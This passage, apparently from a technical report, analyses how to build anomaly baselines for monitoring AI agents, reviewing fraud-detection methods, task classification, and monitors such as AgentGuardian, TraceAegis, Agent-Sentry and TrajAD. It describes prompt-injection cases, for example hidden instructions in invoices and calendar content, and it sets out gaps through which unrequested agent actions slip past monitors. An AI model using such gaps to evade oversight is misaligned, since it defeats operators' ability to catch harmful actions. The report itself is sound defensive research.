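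Bolton and Hand proposed the alternative, peer group analysis, in 2001. According to *A Comprehensive Survey of Data Mining-based Fraud Detection Research* (2010), the method uses a 13-week window to find accounts similar to the target. It then compares the target's average weekly spending with theirs at later dates, measuring the gap relative to the spread of the group. One advantage is that changes affecting everyone cancel out. If all finance staff make twice as many payments at the end of a quarter, a peer comparison flags none of them, although a comparison with each person's own history may flag them all.

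Weston, Adams and colleagues (2007), in *Plastic Card Fraud Detection using Peer Group analysis*, extended the method to several measurements at once. Every midnight, their system summarises an account's recent activity by the average amount spent, the number of transactions and the variety of merchants. It then computes the account's distance from its peers:

d = √((y − μ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (y − μ))

In this formula, y holds the account's three figures, μ holds the peer averages, and C describes how the figures vary and move together among the peers. Fraud among the peers can inflate C and make a fraudulent target look closer to normal. The system therefore keeps only the 75% of peers that are closest to their own peer groups, which should work as long as most peers behave properly. Some accounts have no peers that follow them closely, so Weston and colleagues measure the quality of each peer group to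 find the accounts that suit the method.

Choosing peers by past behaviour is risky for an agent monitor, because the people most similar to a habitual exporter are other habitual exporters. Choosing them by facts that don't depend on the effect in question is safer. Weston and colleagues mention job descriptions as a natural basis for grouping employees. *Unsupervised Machine Learning for Explainable Health Care Fraud Detection* (2022) groups hospitals by their services and patients, then compares the mix of billing codes within each group. Each hospital's peer group contains only hospitals above a similarity threshold, since a fixed group size could bring in dissimilar hospitals and distort the comparison.

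A baseline conditioned on job title can still be too crude. *From Prediction to Explainable Provider Behavior Profiles for Fraud, Waste, and Abuse* (2026) warns that when peer groups are poorly defined, a medical provider can appear to deviate because of their specialty or mix of patients. It also keeps a provider's distance from peers separate from the provider's own change over time. An agent monitor could likewise compare each user with their peers and, separately, with their own history. If the sales employee's exports are normal for her but unusual for her role, a reviewer can ask why she needs them. A colleague whose exports fit his role but differ from his past activity may have taken on new duties, or someone else may be using his account.

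## How is the task type read from a request?

The user's identity and the tool set are usually recorded before a run starts, but the task type may have to be inferred from a sentence or two of ordinary language. "Sort out the Miller invoice" could mean paying it, correcting it or fixing the code that produced it. The software has to classify the request before the agent acts.

### Four methods

The operator doesn't have to guess the task type if the application that starts the run supplies it as a label. When an employee at the invented company clicks "Pay supplier" in the accounting software, the software can label the run "payment". This adds almost no overhead to each run. But the employee can type any request into the comment box beside the button, and the label will still be "payment". The label has to come from the application because an agent that supplied it could choose its own baseline.

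Requests typed into a chat window don't come with a task type, so a classifier has to assign one from a fixed list. *Beyond Static Sandboxing* (Sidik and Rokach, 2026) describes a system that tries to give an agent only the tools its task needs. A small model sorts the user's first message into one of five types, such as email or web research, in under 100 milliseconds. If its confidence is below 0.7, it labels the session "Unknown" and the agent gets read-only tools by default. This happened in about 12% of sessions. At that rate, the invented company would have 1,200 "Unknown" runs a month, far too many to review by hand, so a restrictive default may be the only practical way to handle them.

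Clustering finds task types in past requests, so nobody has to list them in advance. Software turns each request into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. It then groups requests whose embeddings are close and assigns each new request to the nearest group. *Clio* (2024) describes a tool that sorts AI conversations this way. On 19,476 synthetic chats, it recovered the known categories with 94% accuracy, but synthetic chats probably fit their categories more neatly than real requests do.

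Retrieval requires no task types. The monitor looks up the past requests most similar to the new one and uses the effects of those runs as the baseline. With the rank formula given earlier, a 1% threshold needs at least 99 retrieved runs. There seems to be no published test of retrieval for this purpose, and requests with similar wording can have different effects, such as "delete the staging database" and "delete the production database".

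| Method | Input | Output | Cost | Request that fits no type |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Label from the application | The button, form or ticket that started the run | One label | Almost nothing per run, but developers must add labels to each application | Gets a label anyway, unless the form offers "other" |
| Classifier | The request and a fixed list of types | A probability for each type | One model call per request, plus labelled examples for testing | "Unknown", if the list includes it or confidence is low |
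| Clustering | The request and groups of past requests | A group, which a person may name | One embedding per request, plus regular regrouping | Joins the nearest group, unless the operator sets a maximum distance |
| Retrieval | The request and all past requests | A set of similar past runs | One embedding and one search per request, plus storage | Has no baseline, if too few past requests are similar enough |

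### How accurate are the labels?

*Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows* (Tang, Zhou and Chen, 2026) compares three ways of labelling automated workflows by main task. The workflows come from n8n, a platform on which users connect language models to other services, and the researchers tested each method on 200 that they had labelled by hand. Keyword rules were right for 40.5%, partly because words such as "extract" appear in many workflows whose main task is something else. A ready-made classifier with no training on these categories was right for 14.5%. Labelling every workflow "text generation" would have done better, since that category covers about 31% of workflows. A large language model was right for 96%, and its eight errors mostly involved overlapping categories. For example, a report on data is both text generation and data analysis.

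An error rate of 4% would still be a problem for the invented company, because the classifier would mislabel 80 of the 2,000 refactorings each month. If it took them for payments or support replies, nearly all 80 would exceed the limit on file changes, and these false alarms alone would use up most of the 100 reviews the company can carry out.

Single messages are probably harder to label than whole workflows, because they contain less text. Slinko, Golubev and Titov (2026), in *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows*, used a language model to sort about 14,000 messages from software developers into 16 types. They had no formal set of human labels to test it against, so they ran three models on the same 100 sessions. On average, a pair of models gave the same label to 76.1% of messages. If each message has one correct label, at least one model is wrong whenever two disagree,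 so the average error rate of the three must be at least about 12%. It could be higher, because models can also agree on a wrong label.

An operator should mainly count the errors that move a request to a baseline with very different limits. For example, the list separates "debug", which means investigating a failure without fixing it, from "bug fix", and confusing the two changes the expected number of edited files from about zero to several. It matters much less if a question about the project's code is confused with a general programming question, because the expected effects are almost the same.

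The share of requests that fit no category also varies widely. In *SWE-chat* by Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026), a collection of coding sessions from public projects, 31.5% of prompts fell under "other". In *UserSWE* (2026), which sorted the opening messages of 13,530 coding sessions by the symptom and cause they described, the share was 1.3%. The two studies used different categories and also gave their classifiers different information. The *SWE-chat* classifier received each prompt without context, while the *UserSWE* classifier also had the rest of the conversation and a summary of what the agent eventually found, which a monitor can't use. The *UserSWE* labels were also checked on only ten sessions per category. A reader agreed with all of the labels checked, but no errors in ten is compatible with an error rate of up to 26%.

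Adding categories to shrink "other" can leave some categories with far too few requests for a baseline. *ProAgentBench* (2026) left only 0.55% of 7,222 requests uncategorised, but one of its categories contains one request and another contains two. Long lists also seem to make it harder for language models to recognise a request that belongs to none of the categories. In *Intent Recognition and Out-of-Scope Detection using LLMs in Multi-party Conversations* (2025), shortening the list raised the accuracy of two models by 8% to 12%.

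Zaera, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing*, shorten the list automatically. A small classifier handles ordinary requests. When a request looks unlike the training examples, the classifier passes its three best guesses to a larger language model, which picks one or answers that none fits. They tested this on 6,492 real messages to a dialogue system with 42 known intents. Sending every message to the larger model gave an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 0.850, while sending only those the classifier was uncertain about gave between 0.852 and 0.857, so using the larger model less often did not lower the score. Unfamiliar requests remained difficult to recognise. When the larger model handled every message, it found 69.8% of them, but about half of the messages it labelled unfamiliar belonged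 to a known intent.

### The CHABADA experiment

None of these studies tested whether the labels help detect improper behaviour. Gorla, Tavecchia and colleagues (2014) tested this for phone apps in *Checking App Behavior Against App Descriptions*. Their system, CHABADA, compares what an Android app can do with what its app store description leads a user to expect. They collected free apps from the Google Play Store in 2013 and kept 22,521 that had a usable English description and at least one sensitive interface, meaning a function that Android protects with a permission, such as reading the phone's location or sending a text message.

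CHABADA finds 30 topics, which are sets of words that tend to occur together, and calculates how strongly each app's description relates to each topic. It then groups apps with similar topics into 32 clusters. Within each cluster, a one-class support vector machine learns a boundary around the usual combinations of sensitive interfaces, and CHABADA ranks apps by how far they fall outside it. For example, one app in the "navigation and travel" cluster was a London restaurant guide. Unlike most apps there, it retrieved the user's accounts and phone number, which it secretly sent to an advertising service.

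Gorla and colleagues trained CHABADA on ordinary apps and tested it on 172 known malicious apps and the remaining ordinary ones. It flagged 56% of the malicious apps and 16% of the ordinary ones. With the store's own categories in place of the clusters, it flagged 47% and 16%. With no groups, it flagged 24% and 15%. The ungrouped detector still received the words of the descriptions, but as extra columns next to the interfaces, so the comparison supports using the task as a condition instead of adding it to the effect record. The store categories, which resemble labels set by an application, gave most of the benefit.

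The clusters also produced errors. One of the researchers examined the five most unusual apps in each cluster, 160 in total, and judged 42 malicious, 20 dubious and 98 benign. Some of the benign apps were in the wrong cluster, such as a hamster game grouped with religious wallpapers. In the "money" cluster, so many apps collected personal data for advertisers that CHABADA flagged two poker games for not doing so.

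Kuznetsov, Gorla and colleagues (2014), in *Mining Android Apps for Anomalies*, later raised detection to 73.7% with 11% false alarms. They gave more weight to rarely used interfaces, tuned the boundary and removed unusual apps before training. The 11% is not directly comparable with the earlier 16%, because they also left those unusual apps out of the test. A monitor for agents can't exclude legitimate runs in the same way when they look unusual.

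Many of the malicious apps were altered copies of legitimate ones, and the researchers used the description of the original. The description therefore gave an innocent purpose while the app did something extra. Similarly, a user's request to pay an invoice is innocent even if hidden instructions in the invoice make the agent edit files. Agents may be the easier case, because users usually have no reason to disguise their requests, while a dishonest developer can write both the app and its description.

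Agents are also harder to check than apps in other ways. CHABADA discarded descriptions with fewer than ten words left after removing common ones such as "the". Later messages in the sessions that Slinko and colleagues studied average 16 to 19 words before common words are removed. CHABADA also records only whether an app's code contains a call to each interface, while an agent's effects differ from run to run and the size of those effects matters. A store can check an app once before release, but an agent would need a check on every run, and a 16% false alarm rate on 10,000 runs a month would mean 1,600 false alarms.

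### What an uncertain label costs

If a classifier returns probabilities, the monitor can combine the baselines of several types instead of choosing one. With x for the request and t for a task type, the combined baseline is the mixture

p(e | x) = Σₜ p(t | x) · p(e | t)

Tail probabilities combine with the same weights. Suppose 30% of refactorings edit 50 files or more, but only 0.01% of payments do. (The second figure is an assumption, since 1,000 past payments can't establish a rate that low.) An employee asks the agent to pay an invoice, and the classifier gives the request a 10% chance of being a refactoring. If the agent then edits 50 files, the tail probability is

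0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.03

so the run escapes a 1% threshold. For the monitor to flag it, the classifier's probability of refactoring, w, would have to satisfy

w × 0.3 + (1 − w) × 0.0001 < 0.01

which means that w must be below about 3.3%. The quality of the payment baseline hardly affects this limit. Even if payments never edited any files, w would still have to be below 0.01/0.3, or 3.3%. More data on payments would therefore not help, but a better classifier would.

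If the classifier's probabilities are accurate, the mixture correctly estimates how often legitimate requests worded like this one lead to 50 edited files. However, it lets the effect change the label. Among legitimate runs with such a request and at least 50 edited files, 0.03/0.03009, or 99.7%, are refactorings. Passing the run therefore amounts to assuming that the employee wanted a refactoring, which is a milder version of labelling the run by what the agent did. Probabilities this low are also hard to verify. To confirm that fewer than 3.3% of a group of requests are refactorings, the operator needs about 90 hand-checked examples with no refactoring among them.

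The table compares the mixture with three other rules for requests that could be a payment or a refactoring. It assumes that the probabilities are accurate and that nearly every refactoring changes at least one file.

| Rule | 10% chance of refactoring: payment run edits 50 files | Reviews per 100 legitimate runs | 60% chance of refactoring: payment run edits 50 files | Reviews per 100 legitimate runs |
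| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Use the likeliest type (hard label) | Flagged | about 10 | Missed | fewer than 1 |
| Mixture | Missed | about 1 | Missed | about 1 |
| Use the strictest limit among plausible types | Flagged | about 10 | Flagged | about 60 |
| Review every uncertain request | Reviewed | 100 | Reviewed | 100 |

With the hard label, the monitor catches the payment run only when the classifier favours "payment". If the classifier favours "refactoring", the monitor applies the 400-file limit to a payment. The mixture needs the fewest reviews overall, but it lets a payment run edit up to about 125 files even when the chance of refactoring is only 10%. The strictest limit catches the run in both cases but produces many false alarms. These may be quick to resolve because the reviewer often only has to read the request.

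It would often be easier to ask the user before the run whether the request involves changing code. Where that isn't practical, the strictest limit seems right for deletions and payments, and the mixture is probably good enough for edits that are easy to undo.

### Requests that contain several tasks

"Pay the Miller invoice and rename the supplier module" contains two tasks. Slinko and colleagues tell their classifier to choose the dominant one. If it chooses "payment", the monitor will flag the requested edits, and if it chooses "refactoring", the payment will look unusual for the task. *FineServe* (2026), a study of requests to language models, avoids this choice by keeping up to two labels per request.

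The mixture formula doesn't suit such a request, because it describes a user who wants one task or the other. Neither type on its own produces both 30 edited files and a transfer, so a monitor that considers the effects together would find the combination almost impossible. If the two tasks, a and b, don't influence each other, their effects add up, and the probability of e edited files is

P(e | a and b) = Σₖ P(k | a) · P(e − k | b)

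where k is the number of files edited for task a. For this request, the result is close to the refactoring baseline for files, and the same sum applied to transfers is close to the payment baseline. The monitor would no longer notice if hidden instructions in the invoice caused 50 of the edits.

The operator could keep the tighter limits by splitting the request and giving the agent one part at a time. Slinko and colleagues tried something similar for a different purpose, dividing each of 700 programming tasks into three messages. This roughly doubled the agent's costs and didn't consistently change how many tasks it solved. Splitting is therefore easiest to justify when one part involves money or deletion.

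### Sessions that change task

A label based on the first message may no longer fit once the user switches to another type of task. A third of the sessions that Slinko and colleagues collected had at least three user messages, and in these sessions users often switched between types, for example from requesting a feature to asking for a review. Users seem to redirect the goal of a whole session less often. Baumann and colleagues found this in 4.6% of sessions where the agent wrote nearly all the committed code and 8.0% of the others.

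Because a run covers one request, each new user message can start a new run with its own label. Suppose an employee asks an agent to refactor some code and later, in the same session, to make a payment. If the agent edits 50 files after the second message, the monitor should flag the edits. It would miss them if it allowed any effect that suited any request so far in the session.

Later messages can be hard to classify because they often depend on earlier ones. "Yes, do the same for the other one" has no task type by itself, so the classifier needs the previous messages too. If "yes" answers a question from the agent, the classifier also needs that question, which gives the agent some influence over the label.

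A monitor could instead keep a list of what the user currently wants. *SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) builds such lists from recorded coding sessions to simulate the users. Each entry is an intent, such as fixing a bug, with criteria for success and sometimes a condition for raising it, such as a failing test. An intent can be open, blocked until its condition is met, raised by the user, dropped because it no longer applies, or abandoned because the agent has stopped making progress.

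In a monitor, only raised intents would contribute to the baseline. If the employee writes "leave the invoice until next month", the monitor would drop the payment intent, and a later transfer would look unusual. However, Kim and colleagues extract the intents from complete recordings. A monitor that has to update its list during the session would probably make more mistakes.

Sometimes the agent's work changes direction without a new message from the user. For example, an employee asks why supplier payments are failing, and the agent finds a bug in the code. Fixing the bug goes beyond the request, although many users would want it fixed. The monitor should keep the original label, hold the edit and ask the employee, whose answer can supply a new label. If the agent could relabel the run itself, the PocketOS deletion might have passed as part of the task.

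## What have systems that learn from past runs achieved?

Four recent systems use recordings of earlier runs to decide whether an agent is behaving normally. AgentGuardian and TraceAegis learn only from legitimate runs, while Agent-Sentry and TrajAD also learn from examples of attacks or errors. All four examine the agent's tool calls, but none estimates a distribution for the size of an effect, so a permitted call to a clean-up script that deletes three thousand files looks the same as one that deletes three.

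In the terms of Wang and colleagues' survey of agent logs, AgentGuardian and TraceAegis mostly learn from earlier runs, TrajAD checks a run against its task, and Agent-Sentry does both. None of the four appears in the survey's comparison tables, perhaps because Wang and colleagues searched mainly established conferences and journals.

### A set of rules for each role and tool

*AgentGuardian* (Abaev, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes separate rules for each combination of agent role and tool. For example, a research assistant may use a file-reading tool on office documents, while an IT support agent uses the same tool on system settings. If the two agents shared one set of rules, each could read the other's files.

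The operator runs the agent on legitimate requests during a trial period called staging. The system records the order of the tool calls, the input to each one, the agent's written reasoning, and details such as the time of day and the length of the text. It turns each call into a list of 150 numbers and groups similar calls. For each group, it sets a permitted range for the numerical details and a pattern for the text inputs. It builds the pattern from the beginnings and endings that the inputs share, and a language model then simplifies it. The system also builds a graph of which tool followed which. A new call must follow an order in the graph and fit the pattern and ranges of at least one group.

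In the paper's example, a rule lets a research agent's file-reading tool read files between 07:33 and 20:25. Abaev and colleagues say the rule limits the agent to text files in two folders, but the last alternative in the printed pattern matches any name without spaces, so the rule would accept almost any text file. An operator reviewing hundreds of these patterns could easily miss such a mistake.

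The groups of similar calls don't work as task types, because a call passes if it fits any of them, whatever the user asked for. If the invented company used the same agent role for refactorings and payments, an edit that fitted a group learned from refactorings would pass during a payment, unless the agent called its tools in a new order.

Abaev and colleagues tested the system on two applications, one that researches a topic and emails a summary, and one that handles IT complaints. For each application, they used 60 legitimate requests in staging, then tested the system on 40 more legitimate requests and 10 misleading ones.

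| Application | Misleading requests accepted | Legitimate requests wrongly rejected | Legitimate requests flagged after an agent error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Research assistant | 0 of 10 | 5 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| IT support | 2 of 10 | 3 of 40 | 2 of 40 |
| Both | 2 of 20 | 8 of 80 | 6 of 80 |

Ten misleading requests are too few to estimate the miss rate precisely. Two misses in ten give a 95% interval of roughly 3% to 56%, and no misses in ten give an interval of 0% to 31%, so the results can't show that the system works better for one application than for the other. Some of the misleading requests were also easy to detect. The published examples for the research assistant include an email address with two @ signs, which an ordinary web form would reject. The IT examples are more realistic, such as a complaint about a slow computer followed by an instruction to list every user on the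 company's network.

The false alarm rate depends on whether the agent's own errors are counted. The system wrongly rejected 8 of the 80 legitimate requests, or 10%. It also flagged six others in which the underlying model had made a mistake, such as inventing a file name. Abaev and colleagues count these six separately because the alerts were correct, but someone would still have to review them. Including them raises the rate to 17.5%. At that rate, the invented company would have 1,750 alerts a month and could review 100 of them. Strict enforcement would probably produce more alerts, because the test let most numerical details reach twice their learned limit before counting a violation.

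The most useful result comes from Abaev and colleagues, who learned rules from 10, 30 and 60 runs and found that the text patterns became stricter as the number of runs grew. With 10 runs, the pattern for a file-writing tool accepted any text. They had considered testing rules from small samples on the remaining inputs, but rules from 10 runs matched practically everything, so there was little to measure.

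Numerical ranges should widen with more data, since more data usually reveals more legitimate variety. A text pattern, though, depends on finding something that the inputs have in common. Ten varied inputs may have nothing in common, in which case the resulting rule accepts everything. Such a rule raises no false alarms, so an operator who looks only at complaints from users would think it was working well.

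### A rule for each sequence of tools

One role can cover many kinds of work. *TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) divides runs more finely, by the sequence of tools the agent used. It needs only the inputs, outputs and order of the tool calls, which a gateway between the agent and its tools can record.

One of the test agents in TraceAegis directs patients to hospital departments. For a patient with ankle pain and psychological discomfort, the agent looks up the symptoms, asks for a recommendation, and then fetches checklists from orthopaedics and psychiatry. In another run it may contact psychiatry first. TraceAegis infers from past runs which tools must come before others and which can swap places. It then splits this run into two units, one ending in orthopaedics and one in psychiatry, so the order of the two departments no longer matters.

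A language model turns each past unit into a rule, such as "knee pain leads to orthopaedics". It then merges the rules of units that have the same tool sequence, so that either knee pain or arm pain may lead to orthopaedics. To judge a new run, TraceAegis first checks whether each unit's sequence has occurred before. If it has, a language model checks whether the rule's conditions hold. A referral to psychiatry for back pain would fail this check even though its sequence has occurred before.

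Liu and colleagues tested TraceAegis on the clinic agent and on an agent that submits purchasing requests. With DeepSeek-V3 as the language model, it detected 289 of 300 abnormal clinic runs and 280 of 300 abnormal purchasing runs. Liu and colleagues don't state how many normal runs they used for testing, but the published precision and accuracy imply about 300 for each agent, with false alarms on about 10 of the clinic runs (3%) and 21 of the purchasing runs (7%).

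The purchasing test gives the clearest evidence that past runs are useful. In 150 of the abnormal runs, the sequence of tools was familiar but the request went to the wrong place, such as a supplier audit sent to the equipment division instead of the services division. Without the learned rules, GPT-OSS-120B detected 13 of these and DeepSeek-V3 detected 84. With the rules, each detected 130. Past runs contain information about how a particular company organises its purchasing, which a general-purpose model can't be expected to know.

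Liu and colleagues also removed the step that splits runs into units. The F1 score fell from 0.948 to 0.499 with GPT-OSS-120B and from 0.965 to 0.756 with DeepSeek-V3. Without the split, the system merged visits to gynaecology, gastroenterology and oncology into one rule and left the oncology visit out of that rule's conditions.

This is the closest any of the four studies comes to comparing a conditioned baseline with a pooled one, but it probably exaggerates the benefit of conditioning. Without the split, the version with GPT-OSS-120B classified 42% of runs correctly, on a test where random guessing would score 50%. A well-built pooled baseline should not do worse than chance, so part of the drop must come from badly written rules.

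TraceAegis also conditions on the agent's behaviour instead of the user's request. If hidden instructions lead the agent to do a familiar job that the user didn't request, the run may therefore pass as long as its inputs and outputs are consistent with each other.

In another test at a technology company, security staff attacked an agent that searches for software vulnerabilities. TraceAegis detected 132 of the 140 runs in which they disrupted the agent's usual sequence of steps. In one attack, text hidden in a configuration file made the agent write its report before it had finished checking the code. This agent normally works through the same five stages in the same order, so such a change is easy to notice. An agent that refactors code has no such fixed order. The paper doesn't give a false alarm rate for this test.

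### Comparing a tool call with the request

Agent-Sentry uses the user's request directly, without assigning it a task type. For each value the agent passes to a tool, Sequeira and Iqbal record whether it came from the request, from a trusted source, or from content an outsider could have written, such as an email. The agent reports these sources itself, but the system checks some of its reports against the original text.

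The first check is a classifier that computes 17 features of each proposed action, including the number of earlier tool calls and the share of values that appear word for word in the request. The classifier learns from legitimate runs and labelled attacks, and estimates the probability that the action is malicious. It allows the action if the probability is below 0.33 and blocks it at 0.66 or above. Another version replaces the classifier with combinations of 11 hand-written tests.

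If the result is uncertain, Agent-Sentry compares sensitive values, such as recipients and account numbers, with those in past legitimate runs and considers where the current values came from. A language model then judges any cases that remain uncertain, based on the request, the proposed action and a short extract of any outside content that supplied a value.

One case in the tests shows why the user's request matters. In some office tasks, the user asks the agent to email a colleague called Lily White. In another task, the user only wants to delete a calendar event, but hidden instructions tell the agent to email her. A fixed list of permitted recipients would either allow the attack or block the legitimate emails. Agent-Sentry treats the email in the calendar task as uncertain because the address came from retrieved content. The language model then blocks it because the user never asked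 for an email.

The system does much less to check the size of an action. None of the 17 features measures how large a payment is, and the list of known values leaves out amounts because they change every time. A payment of ten times the usual amount to a familiar supplier would therefore pass both checks. Only the language model could flag it, and in the version with the learned classifier, the model reviews only 3.1% of actions.

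According to the paper's abstract, Agent-Sentry blocked 94.3% of successful attacks and allowed 95.1% of legitimate runs. The introduction gives 95.4% for legitimate runs, but the paper's tables support 95.1%. The tables also show that performance depends heavily on the test. Sequeira and Iqbal used two existing benchmarks with hand-written tasks, AgentDojo and AgentDyn, and a larger set of runs based on tasks a language model generated.

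| Training runs | Test runs | Version | Attacks blocked | Legitimate runs allowed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Generated set | Held-out part of the same set | Learned classifier | 96.8% | 96.4% |
| Generated set | Held-out part of the same set | Hand-written tests | 95.3% | 89.3% |
| Generated set | Existing benchmarks | Learned classifier | 90.9% | 64.4% |
| Generated set | Existing benchmarks | Hand-written tests | 95.0% | 79.1% |
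| Existing benchmarks and a tenth of the generated set | Held-out part of the benchmarks | Learned classifier | 91.2% | 69.1% |
| Existing benchmarks | Held-out part of the benchmarks | Hand-written tests | 93.2% | 87.1% |
| Existing benchmarks | The same runs | Hand-written tests | 94.3% | 95.1% |

The figures in the abstract come from the last row, where Sequeira and Iqbal tested the system on the same runs they had fitted it to. They did this to compare it fairly with rival systems, whose policies also draw on full knowledge of each benchmark. The figures are therefore a poor guide to how the system would treat new requests. On held-out benchmark runs, the same version raised false alarms on 12.9% of legitimate runs, compared with 4.9% on the runs it was fitted to.

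The learned classifier did much worse on unfamiliar tasks. Its false alarm rate was 3.6% on held-out runs from the generated set, but 35.6% on the existing benchmarks. Sequeira and Iqbal attribute this partly to new tool sequences and partly to how the requests are worded. In the generated set, users often state at least one important detail, such as the account number. In the benchmarks, they tend to write something like "read payments.txt and pay the bill", so the account number comes from outside content, as it would in an attack. A company could have the same problem if its employees started writing shorter requests.

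Sequeira and Iqbal also tested the language model without the other two checks, so that it used nothing learned from past runs. On the generated set it allowed 98.0% of legitimate runs and blocked 95.4% of attacks, almost the same as the full system, so the learned part did little to improve detection in this test. It did save time, since the full system added about 0.07 seconds to a run, compared with 2.4 seconds for the language model alone. Sequeira and Iqbal warn that attackers can manipulate a language model used this way, and that its accuracy depends on careful instructions. With a basic prompt, the same model allowed only 82.0% of legitimate runs and blocked 75.5% of attacks.

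### Reading the whole run against the instruction

*TrajAD* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes the fullest use of the user's instruction. It trains a small language model to read the instruction together with every step of the run. The model labels the run normal or abnormal and identifies the step where the first error occurred. It is a classifier rather than a baseline, because it doesn't estimate how likely an action is in legitimate runs.

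TrajAD's training data came from valid runs in mathematics, programming, web browsing and other subjects. The researchers created abnormal runs by changing one step of a valid run, for instance by inserting a pointless loop or the wrong tool, and having a language model write the rest. The resulting dataset had 63,484 runs, half of them normal. On held-out runs, TrajAD had an F1 score of 81.8%, compared with 70.4% for the best model without this training. It identified the exact error in 53.8% of cases, while none of the untrained models reached 10%.

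Liu and colleagues then trained a version without any tasks from simulated physical environments, such as household cleaning, and tested it on those tasks. Its F1 score was 83.1%, compared with 83.8% for a version whose training included them. Accuracy at finding the exact error dropped more, from 52.5% to 38.3%. The F1 result is encouraging because a monitor for agents will have to handle new kinds of task.

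A less encouraging explanation is that TrajAD may have partly learned to recognise a language model's writing, which would work equally well in any subject. In many of the abnormal runs, a model wrote everything after the altered step, while the normal runs are unaltered. Testing TrajAD on agents' own errors could rule this out, but all the published tests use artificial errors.

TrajAD also looks for failed tasks, wasted steps and failure to stop, which are different problems from those a monitor of effects looks for. It might give an unrequested deletion the same "wasted step" label as a harmless repeated search.

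### Did the conditions improve detection?

| System | Condition | When it can raise an alert | Test with and without the condition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AgentGuardian | Agent role and tool | Before each tool call | None |
| TraceAegis | Sequence of tools the agent used | After the run | Partial: clinic runs with and without the split into units |
| Agent-Sentry | Source of each value, including the request | Before each action | None for task type or role |
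| TrajAD | Full instruction | At intervals during the run | None |

None of the four studies tests the same monitor with and without the task type or the agent's role. Such tests would have been fairly easy. Abaev and colleagues could have merged the runs of different roles, and the TrajAD researchers could have hidden the instruction. Abaev and colleagues replaced only the language model behind the agents. With a smaller model, agent errors caused 37 legitimate requests to fail instead of 6, but this doesn't show whether conditioning on role helps.

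The results therefore show that monitors with some knowledge of context can detect many prepared attacks, but they don't show how much the context contributed. Stronger evidence for conditioning still comes from the CHABADA experiment on phone apps, in which Gorla and colleagues tested a detector with and without grouping the apps.

It is also unclear how well the systems would handle new tasks. AgentGuardian's test requests involve the same kind of work as its staging requests and differ in details such as the topic, year and email address. Both of TraceAegis's main test agents follow fixed workflows. Only Agent-Sentry and TrajAD were tested on tasks from a different source or subject, and their results conflict. The Agent-Sentry result is probably the better guide for an operator, because people wrote the benchmark tasks independently of the training set. However, only the legitimate tasks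 in that test were new. The learned version blocked 90.9% of attacks, but this is weak evidence that it would stop an attack with an unfamiliar goal, because Sequeira and Iqbal had taken the attackers' goals in their generated set from the same two benchmarks.

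## How finely should runs be divided?

AgentGuardian groups past runs by agent role and tool, while TraceAegis groups them by the sequence of tools the agent used. An operator could also use much coarser groups, but these mix unlike runs, so an effect that is abnormal for one kind of run can look normal because it is common in another. Much finer groups may contain too few runs to show what is abnormal.

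Suppose 200 of the invented company's 2,000 monthly refactorings only correct comments in the code, and none of them modifies more than ten files. A monitor with one baseline for all refactorings would pass a comment correction that rewrites 300 files, because the limit is 400. If the 200 comment corrections had their own stratum, the tail probability would be 1/201, or about 0.5%, and the monitor would flag the run.

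Finer division leaves fewer runs in each cell. Suppose the company divides its 10,000 runs by 20 task types, 50 users and three environments. That makes 3,000 cells, with an average of 3.3 runs each. Most cells would probably have fewer, because a few users and tasks tend to account for much of the total.

With three past runs in a cell, the monitor could flag any new run whose effect exceeds all three. If the new run is legitimate and resembles the others, each of the four is equally likely to have the largest effect, so the false alarm rate is 25%. With n past runs, the rate is 1/(n + 1). This formula is accurate for effects such as bytes sent, where two runs rarely have the same value. The actual rate is lower for effects with many ties, such as file changes in payment runs, which are almost always zero.

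At 25%, the company would have 2,500 false alarms a month and could review only 100 of them. Collecting more data would take too long, because an average cell needs 30 months to reach 99 runs, and by then updates to the agent would probably have made the oldest runs a poor guide.

### Conformal p-values

The rank formula used earlier, u = (k + 1)/(n + 1), gives a conformal p-value. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) describes how to compute one from any anomaly score. The operator trains a scoring model on some of the past runs, then uses it to score the new run and n other legitimate runs, called the calibration runs. Here k is the number of calibration runs whose scores are at least as extreme as the new run's. The monitor flags the new run if u is no greater than the chosen threshold, α.

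The chance of flagging a legitimate run is then at most α because, as with the cell of three runs, a legitimate new run is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the ranking. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) adds that the guarantee is largely independent of the scoring model.

A poor scoring model therefore doesn't cause extra false alarms, but it can cause misses. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) tested monitors that use a language model's internal activations to predict whether an agent will obey malicious instructions. One monitor ranked a harmful attempt above a harmless one 92% of the time, but with its threshold set for 5% false alarms, it detected none of the 38 cases with a harmful attempt. Gao had planned for at least 40 such cases and considers the test too small, but detecting none of 38 is still a very poor result.

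Since u can't be lower than 1/(n + 1), a threshold of 1 in 1,000 needs at least 999 comparable runs, and a 1% threshold needs at least 99. With 20 task types, the company has about 500 runs of each type a month, so an average type would reach 999 runs in two months, while an average cell among the 3,000 would take 25 years.

Conformal methods usually set an infinite limit when data is scarce. *Class Adaptive Conformal Training* (2026) describes this rule for image classes and similar categories with fewer than 1/α − 1 examples. A monitor with an infinite limit never raises an alert, so in a cell with three runs, the operator can have either a 25% false alarm rate or no alerts. The second option is easy to overlook, as with the text patterns that AgentGuardian learned from ten runs.

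Coarse scores can also stop a monitor from raising alerts. *PrefixGuard* (2026) describes a system that warns when an agent's run is likely to fail, based on which of several risk states the run has reached. With a 10% false alarm target, 25 of 48 versions raised no alerts on any test run, because so many successful calibration runs had reached the highest-risk state that flagging it would have exceeded the target. The problem came from how the system divided levels of risk, not kinds of task, but an effect count with only a few possible values could cause it too.

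### How far the actual rate can be from the target

The conformal guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets an operator might have collected. An operator has only one set, and the false alarm rate it produces may be well above or below α. For scores without ties, Bates and colleagues give the distribution of the actual rate as

Beta(ℓ, n + 1 − ℓ)

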